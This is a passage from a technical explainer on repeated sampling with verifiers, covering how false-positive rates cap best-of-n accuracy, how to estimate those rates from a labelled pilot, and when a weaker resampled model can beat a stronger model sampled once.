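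Iyengar found that letting only p vary is not enough, because on GPQA both of the judges' rates were also related to problem difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.54 for t and 0.65 for f. Iyengar predicted how much success would improve if a majority vote of nine judge calls replaced a single call. With 64 samples, pooling the judges' rates gave a predicted gain of 10.0 percentage points, while averaging the formula over the pilot problems' own answers and verdicts gave 4.6. The actual gain was 4.8.

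### Why coverage also rises more slowly than the average suggests

Coverage is also concave in p, so pooling overstates it. Iyengar gives an example from the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues used, on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average single-shot accuracy of 27%. If its accuracy were 27% on every problem, coverage with ten samples would be 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%, but the actual figure is 61%.

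The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If it never solved them, its accuracy on the other 84 would average 41%, and coverage could not exceed 66%. The hardest third of the problems therefore accounts for most of the gap.

These problems can be solved, since coverage on the same set reaches 98% with 10,000 samples. Variation in p delays coverage without lowering its eventual level, as long as p is above zero for every problem. But it lowers the accuracy limit when f is above zero, because on a hard problem the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer before a correct one is sampled.

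On a single problem, the failure rate (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks exponentially with the number of samples n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average over many problems can follow a power law if a small fraction of them have extremely low values of p. After n samples, the unsolved problems are mainly those with p around 1/n or lower. If the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to x^α, the average failure rate is proportional to n^(−α). Meir and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. With that exponent, halving the share of unsolved problems takes nearly eight times as many samples.

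### From a sharp plateau to a slow approach

False positives can make accuracy level off quickly, even on a benchmark with very hard problems. If f and t are both at least 10% on every problem, the verifier accepts at least 10% of samples on each one. After 50 samples, it has accepted something on more than 99% of the problems, even those that the model never solves, so further sampling barely changes accuracy. The gap between accuracy and the benchmark's limit then shrinks exponentially, because Iyengar's bound for a single problem applies to every problem.

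If f is close to zero on some problems, those that are also hard for the model can stay unanswered for a long time. When the verifier finally accepts an answer to one of them, it may well be correct. Accuracy therefore keeps rising long after the other problems have reached their limits. The table compares two verifiers with an average f of 5%, on problems where p is 1% and t is 100%:

| Samples | f = 5% on every problem | f = 0 on half, 10% on the other half |
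|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% |
| 30 | 14% | 17% |
| 100 | 17% | 36% |
| 300 | 17% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 55% |
| No limit | 17% | 55% |

The two verifiers look the same with ten samples. By 100 samples, the first has stopped improving, while the second has covered only about two-thirds of the distance to its limit.

With only two values of f, the second curve still flattens by 1,000 samples. If f varies continuously down to zero, flattening may take far more samples. Iyengar proves that when the share of problems with f below x is at most proportional to x^a, the gap to the limit after n samples is at most roughly proportional to n^(−a). One of Iyengar's simulated verifiers has an average f of 10%, but f varies so much between problems that a is 0.2, so halving the bound on the gap takes 32 times as many samples.

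This is only an upper bound on the gap. Problems with a low f reach their limits quickly if the model often solves them, since the chance of acceptance is at least tp. If p is much smaller than f, the problem has a low limit and adds little to the gap. The slow approach comes from problems where p and f are both small but p is not negligible compared with f.

Real tests can vary in this way. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the public tests from CodeContests and found an f of zero on most problems and much higher values on a few. On this benchmark, a power law, which keeps rising, predicted success beyond the pilot almost as well as the formula. Its average error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the formula. With a simulated verifier whose average f was 10%, the power law failed to predict the plateau, and its average error was 7.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the formula.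 A benchmark curve that is still rising after thousands of samples may therefore have a limit well below 100%, and its remaining gains may come from a few hard problems with unusually good tests.

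## Measuring the rates on a labelled pilot

Calculating a benchmark's limit requires p, t and f for each problem, and a pilot is the usual way to estimate them. This involves sampling answers to a modest number of problems, running the verifier on them, and finding out which are correct. A selection rule's accuracy at small n does not determine its limit, so measuring accuracy alone is not enough.

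### Collecting answers, verdicts and labels

The first step is to choose problems at random from the kind the system will face. The number of problems often matters more than the number of samples on each. In the two-type model of Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is 96% on easy problems and 37% on hard ones. The average over 100 randomly chosen problems therefore has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, even with no measurement error on any problem. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) forecasts success over 60 attempts from five attempts at each of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, with 95% confidence intervals 25 to 30 points wide.

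The next step is to sample several answers per problem, using the same model, prompt and temperature as the final system. Judging difficulty from the problem text is a poor substitute for sampling. In *Give Up to Get More*, strong language models rated the difficulty of 128 MATH problems. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.81 with the success rates of Llama-3-70B, but only 0.36 to 0.40 with those of the much weaker Pythia models.

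*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) recommends using any extra samples on the problems that look hardest, because those problems determine coverage at large n. These problems also yield many wrong answers for estimating f, but few correct ones for estimating t.

The verifier should check every sample, even after it has accepted one. If it gives scores, the pilot data should include them so that different thresholds can be tried later. If it is a judge whose verdict varies from call to call, running it several times on the same answer shows how much the verdict varies.

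The labels must come from a stronger check than the verifier. For code, this can be a much larger test set, as HumanEval+ was for HumanEval. For other tasks, it may be reference answers or human experts. Human labellers should not see the verifier's verdict, because it may influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own labelling form.

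The stronger check can also be faulty. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 problems from MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises. On these problems, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it, mainly because of a bug in how the extended tests compared very large numbers. Keeping the problems would have made correct programs look like false positives.

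Someone who can label only a few answers can start with the accepted ones. The accept/reject formula depends only on s, the share of samples that the verifier accepts, and tp, the share that are both correct and accepted. Measuring s takes no labels, and measuring tp takes labels only on accepted answers. On a problem with p = 5%, t = 100% and f = 0.3%, the verifier accepts about 53 of 1,000 samples, and labelling those 53 gives as much information about the limit as labelling all 1,000. Labelling rejected answers too helps to estimate p and t separately, which shows whether the verifier is rejecting many correct answers.

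### Estimating p from a few samples

The share of a problem's samples that are correct is an unreliable estimate of p when there are only a few samples. With eight samples, a problem with p = 5% yields no correct answers about two times in three. The estimate is then zero, which implies that the model can never solve the problem.

Shrinkage improves the estimate by using the results on the other problems. The common method assumes that p follows a beta distribution across problems, with parameters α and β. The probability of seeing c correct answers among n samples is then

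C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. Kazdan and colleagues choose the α and β that make the observed counts on all the problems most likely. The estimate for a single problem is then

(α + c) / (α + β + n)

This is the same as adding α + β imaginary samples to the problem, α of them correct. Suppose the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, so that p averages 25% across problems:

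| Correct answers | Raw estimate of p | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 15% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 45% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 85% |
| 0 of 64 | 0% | 0.8% |

The adjustment matters less as the samples accumulate.

The estimate of p for each problem is uncertain, so forecasts should average over the plausible values of p instead of using the estimate alone. After no correct answers in eight samples, p has a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 9.5, which gives a 31% chance that ten more samples include a correct answer. Fixing p at the distribution's mean of 5% gives 40%, and using the raw estimate of zero gives 0%. Coverage and the accuracy limit are both concave in p, so raw estimates tend to make them too low, while a pooled p makes them too high.

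Tironi and colleagues tested a mixture of up to four beta distributions on 104 combinations of model and benchmark. They used five attempts per problem to predict both the probability that 60 attempts would all be correct and the average coverage over 1 to 60 attempts. Across three collections of problems, predictions from the raw rates were off by 13 to 15 points on average, while those from the fitted mixture were off by 1.4 to 6.6 points. Counting successes directly was more accurate than the mixture when the pilot already had as many attempts as the forecast covered.

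A single beta distribution can fit badly if the model never solves some of the problems. Iyengar sometimes puts these problems in a separate group with p = 0, or fits a distribution with no assumed shape.

The same method works for t, using the verdicts on correct answers, and for f, using the verdicts on wrong answers. A problem with no correct samples provides no evidence about t, so its estimate of t comes entirely from other problems, most of them easier. That estimate is probably too high, since the verifiers in *Variation in Verification* accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems.

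Unlabelled answers can also help to estimate p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the equation for s to get

p = (s − f) / (t − f)

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (t), 10% of wrong answers (f) and 26% of all samples (s), the share of samples that are correct (p) is (s − f)/(t − f) = 0.16/0.80, or 20%. The labelled pilot supplies t and f, and s can come from any number of unlabelled answers. Errors in t and f carry over to p, and a small gap between t and f magnifies them. With t = 90%, f = 30% and s = 50%, the 95% interval for p is about 21 points wide when the pilot has 200 labels, half of them on correct answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one of a judge's two error rates from only three labels on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

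### Why the false-positive rate is hardest to measure

The limit depends on the ratio t/f, so the error in estimating the limit depends on the relative error in each rate. If t is 90%, 100 correct answers are enough to estimate it with a relative standard error of about 3%. For a small f, the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of wrong answers the verifier accepts. If f is 1%, a relative standard error of about a third requires about ten accepted wrong answers, which means testing about 1,000.

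Often the verifier accepts none of the wrong answers in the pilot. This does not show that f is zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the calculation for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability f, the chance that it accepts none of m is (1 − f)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on f:

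1 − 0.05^(1/m)

For 100 wrong answers, this is 2.95%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives almost the same figure as 3/m. The table shows how low the accuracy limit could be if f were at this upper limit and t were 100%:

| Wrong answers checked, none accepted | Upper limit on f | Accuracy limit at p = 5% | At p = 20% | At p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 36% | 72% | 91% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 64% | 89% | 97% |
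| 300 | 1.0% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% | 99% | 99.7% |

If the verifier rejects all 100 wrong answers in a pilot, that is good evidence of a high limit for a problem that the model solves half the time. For a problem with p = 5%, the limit could still be anywhere from 64% to 100%. The same formula can be used to choose the size of the pilot. A limit of 95% at p = 5% requires f to be at most 0.28%, and confirming this takes about 1,080 wrong answers if the verifier accepts none of them, or about 1,700 if it accepts one.

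These figures assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. If f varies between problems, many wrong answers to a few problems provide much less evidence about its average than the same number spread over many problems. Suppose f is 50% on one problem in ten and zero on the rest, so it averages 5%. With one wrong answer from each of 100 problems, the chance of seeing no acceptances is 0.6%. With ten wrong answers from each of ten problems, it is 35%, because the pilot may include none of the problems where the verifier fails.

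### Mistakes that bias the estimates

If the verifier's own verdicts are used as labels, the measured f is zero and the estimated limit is 100% by definition. Labels from a similar judge can also make f too low and the limit too high, though by less, because the judge and the verifier may accept the same wrong answers.

A verifier's overall accuracy can also mislead. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge may look accurate only because it accepts most answers and most answers are correct. If p is 90%, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but t and f are both 100%, so its verdicts are useless for selection.

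Pooling the rates usually makes the limit too high, as the easy and hard problems showed. Pooling scores across problems can also make a scored verifier look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a judge gave higher scores to patches for issues that the agent solved more often. Its AUC was 0.79 over all patches but 0.75 among patches for the same issue, which are the only ones that selection compares.

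Some pilot problems may have no accepted answers. Most of these problems are hard, so dropping them tends to inflate the limit. It is safer to bound the limit, as Stroebl and colleagues do. If the verifier accepts nothing on 15% of the problems and the limit on the others averages 80%, the overall limit is between 68% and 83%, depending on whether the limit on the missing problems is taken as 0% or 100%. This uncertainty matters less for a system that will draw fewer samples than the pilot did, because it will seldom submit anything on those problems.

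The rates from one generator may not hold for another. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) treats the chance of acceptance as a property of each wrong answer and argues that measuring it requires the generator's own errors. Han cites research by Tsui on 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A test on deliberately inserted errors could therefore make f look much too low.

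### How accurate the forecasts are

Iyengar tested this approach on public datasets with many recorded samples per problem, using some samples as the pilot and the rest to measure the true results at larger n. Most pilots had 8 to 64 samples per problem, but those on SWE-bench Verified had only two to six patches per issue. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, over all values of n beyond the pilot:

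| Data and verifier | Quantity predicted | Largest n | Formula with fitted rates | Power law | Raw rates per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | Accept/reject success | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 | – |
| CodeContests, public tests | Accept/reject success | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval, original tests | Accept/reject success | About 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
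| SWE-bench Verified, judge with a threshold | Accept/reject success | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge's highest score | Top-score success | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| MATH and CodeContests | Coverage | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, 175 different systems | Coverage | 25–167 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The formula's largest advantage in percentage points came with the simulated verifier and 32 pilot samples per problem. This setting favoured the formula because the simulated verifier behaved as the fitted model assumed, with t fixed at 90% and f following a beta distribution across problems. With real tests on CodeContests and HumanEval, the advantage was only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

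Curve fitting predicted coverage slightly better on MATH and CodeContests, because false positives don't make coverage plateau. For the last row, Iyengar treated each of 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as one attempt, and the two methods were statistically tied. When small pilots contained only the oldest systems, every method badly underestimated coverage, because later systems were much stronger.

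The power law also did better for top-score selection, where the formula depends on rare high scores. Replacing the observed tails of the score distributions with normal tails turned an overestimate of about 5 points at 16 patches into an underestimate of about 7.

These forecasts are all for larger values of n on the pilot's own problems, so they leave out the error from choosing a limited set of problems. In a separate test, Iyengar used half of the CodeContests problems to predict success on the other half under 13 configurations. The largest error among the configurations averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget. Most of that error came from differences between the two halves.

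### Why pooled judge rates overstated the gain on GPQA

On GPQA, pooling the judges' rates roughly doubled the predicted gain from a majority vote of nine calls, because both rates varied with problem difficulty and were apparently higher on easier problems. Iyengar ruled out a poor estimate of how p varies as the cause. A more flexible distribution for p did not help, while using each problem's true rates brought the formula within 0.2 points of a simulation.

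A made-up example shows how pooling can double the forecast. Half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and the arrows show the change from one judge call to a majority of nine:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot accuracy, p | 70% | 5% | 37.5% |
| True-positive rate, t | 85% → 95% | 50% → 50% | 83% → 92% |
| False-positive rate, f | 65% → 75% | 35% → 20% | 42% → 33% |
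| Limit using each group's own rates | 75% → 75% | 7% → 12% | – |
| Limit using the pooled t and f | 82% → 87% | 9% → 13% | – |

The average limit rises by 2 points, but the formula predicts a rise of 4 from the pooled rates. The extra calls reject more wrong answers only on the hard problems, where the model rarely produces a correct answer to select. On the easy problems, most judges accept a typical wrong answer, so a majority vote accepts wrong answers more often than a single judge does. Three-quarters of the wrong answers come from hard problems, so the pooled f falls, and the formula applies that fall to the easy problems too.

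Applying the formula to each pilot problem's own answers and verdicts, then averaging the results, avoids this error because it keeps each problem's p, t and f together. On SWE-bench Verified, letting the rates vary by issue also cut the error for a judge with a threshold from 5.4 points to 2.7. But separate rates for each problem are harder to estimate, and on CodeContests they increased the error from 2.1 points to 2.6.

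Iyengar chooses between the two models by fitting both to half of each problem's pilot samples and keeping the one that better predicts success on the full pilot. This gave errors of 2.4 points on CodeContests, 1.7 on HumanEval and 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified, all still lower than the power law's.

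## Checking whether a stronger model sampled once would do better

Instead of sampling a weak model many times, a user could sample a stronger model once. If the stronger model's single-sample accuracy is above the weak model's accuracy limit, no number of weak samples will match it. If it is below the limit, enough weak samples will do better, but the number needed may be too large to be worthwhile.

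### The largest tolerable false-positive rate

On a single problem, the weak model can overtake the strong one only if its odds of being right after checking exceed the strong model's odds:

p/(1 − p) × t/f > q/(1 − q)

Rearranging this gives the condition on the verifier:

f/t < p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

For p = 30% and q = 90%, the right-hand side is 0.429 × 0.111, or about 0.048. The verifier must be more than 21 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. The table gives the largest tolerable f/t for other pairs of models:

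| Weak model's accuracy, p | q = 50% | q = 70% | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.0058 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.0011 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.048 | 0.0043 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.010 |

The language-model judges that Iyengar studied on MATH-500 had an average f/t of 0.54. A verifier with that ratio on a given problem would fail in every case here except the one where both models are right half the time.

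The weak model also needs fewer samples when the verifier meets the condition by a wider margin. With p = 30%, q = 90% and t = 90%, it overtakes the strong model after 9 samples if f is 2% and after 15 if f is 4%, but never if f is 5%.

Over a benchmark, the strong model's accuracy q should be compared with the average of the weak model's limits on individual problems. Using the pooled formula instead can reverse the comparison. In the two-type model, that formula gives a limit of 84% when the true limit is 72%, so best-of-n with the weak model would seem able to beat a strong model with 78% accuracy when it cannot.

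Measuring q, the stronger model's accuracy with one sample, is much easier than measuring the limit on best-of-n accuracy. It takes one answer per problem and no verifier, and with 200 problems the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points if q is 85%. The same strong check must grade both models' answers, because weak tests inflate q too.

### The experiment on HumanEval+ and MBPP+

Stroebl and colleagues made this comparison on both benchmarks, using the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge correctness. Their models included Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, CodeT5p 16B, the CodeGen and Code Llama families, Phi-3, Cohere's Command models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, at a temperature of 0.8. For Command Light, they sampled 1,000 per task on HumanEval+ so that fewer tasks would have no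 passing program.

They left out 14 HumanEval+ tasks and 29 MBPP+ tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. On the remaining tasks, the verifier accepted every correct program, so t was 100% and only false positives could lower the limit. Including those tasks made no significant difference to the results.

For each model, they plotted single-shot accuracy against the accuracy of the programs that passed the original tests, which estimates the model's limit with unlimited samples. On both benchmarks the relation was close to linear across model families, and weaker models had lower limits. A model whose limit is below GPT-4o's single-shot accuracy cannot match a single GPT-4o answer by resampling, and they report many such cases.

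The main estimates left out tasks on which none of a model's programs passed. This probably makes the weak models look more accurate than they are, since such tasks are mostly hard. The upper and lower bounds described earlier account for these tasks by counting future accepted programs on them as all correct or all wrong. If q is above the upper bound, the strong model does better whatever would have happened on the missing tasks. If q is between the bounds, the comparison is unresolved.

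Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On both benchmarks, the relation was steeper on tasks where fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. On MBPP+, these were 128 of the 321 tasks. The verifier therefore strongly affects how far a weak model falls short.

Some of the programs counted as wrong may be defensible. The exercises often don't specify what a program should do with unusual inputs, and on one task some programs failed because they raised an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but they did not test this.

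In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to follow rules on naming, line length and comments. Wrong programs that passed the original tests broke these rules more often than correct programs did. A comparison based only on correctness may therefore understate the drawbacks of relying on a weak model.

### Newer models and real software

The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier. Repeating the experiment with current coding agents would require new data. Iyengar found no public dataset with more than about 25 labelled attempts by one agent at each SWE-bench issue. Collecting 64 attempts per issue would take about 32,000 runs.

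The closest substitute, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), has only one attempt per issue. It used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The method adds tests for relevant code that the existing tests never run. It then creates plausible but wrong versions of the reference fix and adds tests to catch those that still pass. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of those patches (20%) failed the stronger ones.

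Stronger tests can also reject valid fixes that differ from the reference. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand, found this problem on 53 of the 500 issues, and corrected those tests. Without the new tests for those 53 issues, the rest would still reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

They also tested 29 models that all worked through the same simple agent, which could only run shell commands. The first two columns below give results for six of these models. The other two follow from them if the stronger tests define the truth:

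| Model | Passed original tests | Also passed stronger tests | Precision | False-positive rate, f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 71.8% | 56.8% | 79% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 45.0% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 72% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 70% | 2.5% |

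Precision lies between 66% and 79% for all 29 models and rises only slightly with capability, unlike the steep relation on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. These figures are pooled across issues, so they don't show that a weaker model could overtake a stronger one by resampling. Llama 4 Scout's precision of 70% is higher than Claude 4.5 Opus's single-shot accuracy of 58%, but Scout's few accepted patches probably come mostly from issues that are easy for it. Its pooled precision therefore likely overstates the accuracy it could reach by resampling. Calculating that limit would require many patches per issue.

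Weak tests can inflate q. In the same data, Claude 4.5 Opus scores 16 points higher on the original tests than on the stronger ones. Taking q from the original tests and the weak model's limit from the stronger ones would therefore give the strong model an unfair advantage of 16 points. The tests can also affect which model is chosen as the strong one. The agent that led the leaderboard with 78.8% on the original tests fell to fifth place, with 62.2%, on the stronger ones.

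### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

In the table, f rises about fifteenfold from the weakest model to the strongest. This matches what Iyengar found on HumanEval, where f rose from 1.5% to 31% and its rank correlation with single-shot accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, and three models tested on CodeContests followed the same order.

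A verifier may catch a larger fraction of a weak model's mistakes, but a larger share of the weak model's accepted answers can still be wrong because it is right less often. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and let p be the chance that one sample is correct. For a weak model with p = 10% and f = 1.5%, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.0135), or 88%. For a strong model with p = 90% and f = 31%, it is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.031), or 97%. The strong model's mistakes are about 21 times as likely to pass, but its odds of being right before checking are 81 times as high, so its accepted answers have about four times the odds of being right.

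On SWE-bench Verified, these two effects nearly cancel. Claude 4.5 Opus's odds of writing a correct patch are 23 times Llama 4 Scout's, but its f is 15 times as high, so the odds that an accepted patch is correct are only 1.5 times as high. If f rose faster than the odds of writing a correct patch, the stronger model would have a larger share of wrong patches among those accepted.

The test should therefore use the false-positive rate f for the weak model's own mistakes. If someone measured f on the strong model's mistakes and got 31%, they would calculate an accuracy limit of 26% for the weak model in the example, instead of 88%. They might then reject a weak model that could have done well.

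Language-model judges also miss more of the mistakes that strong models make. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to mathematics problems and accepted 32% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the difference is not simply due to the models failing on different problems. Weak models more often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, which made the answer look sound.

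When a verifier gives scores, the choice of threshold may partly explain why it accepts a stronger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce.

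The reward models gave the larger model's answers higher scores overall, whether right or wrong. With a single threshold, both t and f therefore differ between the two generators, so comparing f alone is misleading. Unit tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to adjust.

### How Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook o1-Preview

The strongest apparent counterexample comes from Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi's *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025). They sampled 200 answers per question from Gemini 1.5 Pro and used the same model to choose among them. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored o1-Preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

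Gemini checked each answer 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The answer's score was the share of favourable verdicts. If the three highest-scoring answers disagreed and their scores were within five percentage points of each other, Gemini compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the answer that won the most pairings was submitted.

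The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveBench is a collection of tests in mathematics, reasoning and other subjects:

| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one sample | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Gemini, majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Gemini, highest score of 200 | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
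| Gemini, highest score plus comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-Preview, one sample | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Each score comes from a single run. The leads of one, four and two questions on AIME and the LiveBench tests could easily be due to chance. The o1-Preview scores are published figures. When Zhao and colleagues ran the model themselves, it got 26% on AIME instead of 44%, and 77% on LiveBench Reasoning instead of 67%. The 77% would put it ahead of Gemini's 69%.

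The lead on MATH is too large to be chance, but the two models were almost equally accurate there with one sample. When p is that close to q, the largest tolerable f/t is close to 1, so even a poor verifier can be enough. A majority vote was already much more accurate than o1-Preview.

On the other three benchmarks, Gemini started far behind, and the improvement over a single sample is large whichever o1-Preview scores are right. The premise that a fixed check judges each answer separately fails here, because Gemini's first selection step used the highest average score. The result of that step therefore depended on what share of the top-scoring answers were right, not on the average error rates of a single threshold.

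On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 answers was correct, and it scored 98%. The most common wrong answer appeared 124 times and scored 36%, while the highest-scoring wrong answer scored 76%. On six problems from the previous year's exam, a version of the check with a fixed threshold had accepted 93% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones. If the same rates held on this problem, the accuracy of accept/reject selection would be limited to about 6%. Choosing the highest-scoring answer instead found the correct one, although a single problem cannot show how often that would happen.

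On questions with at least one correct sampled answer, accuracy also rose with the number of samples, even though the number of checks per answer stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues call this implicit scaling and suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. This would help top-score selection, because only one such answer has to get the highest score.

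The pairwise comparisons depart further from the test's assumptions because the verdict on an answer depends on the other answers in the pool. They added 10 correct answers on LiveBench Math and 3 on LiveBench Reasoning. Without them, Gemini would have matched o1-Preview's published score on AIME and scored lower than o1-Preview on both LiveBench tests. A limit calculated from one verdict per answer does not apply to this procedure. The procedure may have its own limit, but accuracy had not levelled off at 200 samples.

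Zhao and colleagues estimated the cost of the full checking procedure at about $650 per question, or $200 if it discarded weak answers after ten checks each. The result shows that heavy verification can make up for a weaker generator, but it costs far more than generating a single answer.

### When the gap or the budget is small

A weaker model with filtering may also beat a stronger model sampled once because it is only slightly weaker. In *Variation in Verification*, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma2-27B's on 181 mathematics problems of similar difficulty. When GPT-4o filtered 64 answers per problem from each model, the accuracy gap between their accepted answers shrank to 2.5 points. If filtering raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 2.5 points, the smaller model with filtering was more accurate than the larger one sampled once.

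In that case, q would be below the smaller model's limit, so the result would agree with the test. But GPT-4o is probably better at mathematics than either Gemma model. When the verifier is a strong model, users should also consider asking it for the answer directly.

Iyengar found that the weaker model can also do better when the budget is small. In one experiment on MATH, a sample from Llama-3-8B-Instruct used 1 unit of the budget and each call to a simulated verifier used 0.25. A single sample from Llama-3-70B used between 7.8 and 8.75 units, depending on how Iyengar calculated them. With a budget of 4 units per problem, a rule that always used the strongest model could not submit any answers, while three checked samples from the weaker model solved 36% of the problems.

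The test assumes that the user's budget covers a sample from the strong model, which it did not here. Across all budgets, always using the strongest model scored about 12 points below the best choice on MATH, though it came close to the best at large budgets. On CodeContests, with public tests as the verifier, the same rule scored about 0.9 points below the best choice, and it was the best choice when both models cost the same per token.

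Even when the strong model is affordable, the weak one can do better for the same money. Suppose a strong sample costs 8.75 units and a weak sample with its check costs 1.25, so one strong answer costs as much as seven weak ones. On a problem where the weak model has p = 30%, t = 90% and f = 10%, seven samples give a success rate of 75%, which approaches 79% as the number of samples grows. At this budget, the weak model is better if q is below 75%. If q is between 75% and 79%, the weak model needs a larger budget to overtake a single strong answer, and if q is above 79%, no budget is large enough.

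## Choosing how many samples to draw and how strict to be

In the comparisons so far, a wrong answer and an empty submission count as equally bad. On that basis, extra samples never make accept/reject selection with a fixed threshold worse, so only the cost of computation limits how many to draw. But a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. A program with a hidden bug may go into use, whereas an empty submission leaves the task for someone to do by hand. If wrong answers are harmful enough, the best number of samples can be very small even when computation is free.

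### When to make another attempt

Let a correct answer be worth 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −c. On a single problem, the system makes attempt n + 1 only if the verifier has rejected the first n samples, which has probability (1 − s)ⁿ. That attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability tp and an accepted wrong one with probability f(1 − p). Allowing it therefore changes the expected reward by

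(1 − s)ⁿ × (tp − c × f(1 − p))

This is positive if the odds that an accepted answer is correct, tp to f(1 − p), are greater than c. Put as a probability, the attempt is worth making only if

precision of an answer accepted at that attempt > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, precision has to exceed 50% for answering to be worthwhile. If it does four times as much harm, precision has to exceed 80%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing models. The instructions would state how confident a model must be to answer, and the scoring would deduct the matching penalty for each wrong answer. For a required confidence of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper's example gives it as 2.

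In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) derives the formula with an added penalty for computation. On a single problem with fixed rates, the part in brackets is the same at every attempt, so the system should either sample until the verifier accepts something or not start at all. In Emadi's example, p = 20%, t = 90%, f = 5% and c = 5. Precision is 82%, just below the required 83%, so every attempt lowers the expected reward, even without the computation penalty.

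A limit such as three attempts makes sense only if precision falls from one attempt to the next, as it does across a mixture of easy and hard problems. In the two-type model of Llama 3.1 8B, precision falls from 84% at the first attempt to 58%, 42% and 38% at the next three. Comparing these figures with c/(1 + c) gives the best number of attempts:

| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Precision required | Best n | Reward per 100 problems at the best n | Reward with no limit on attempts |
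|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41% | 3 | 52 | 52 |
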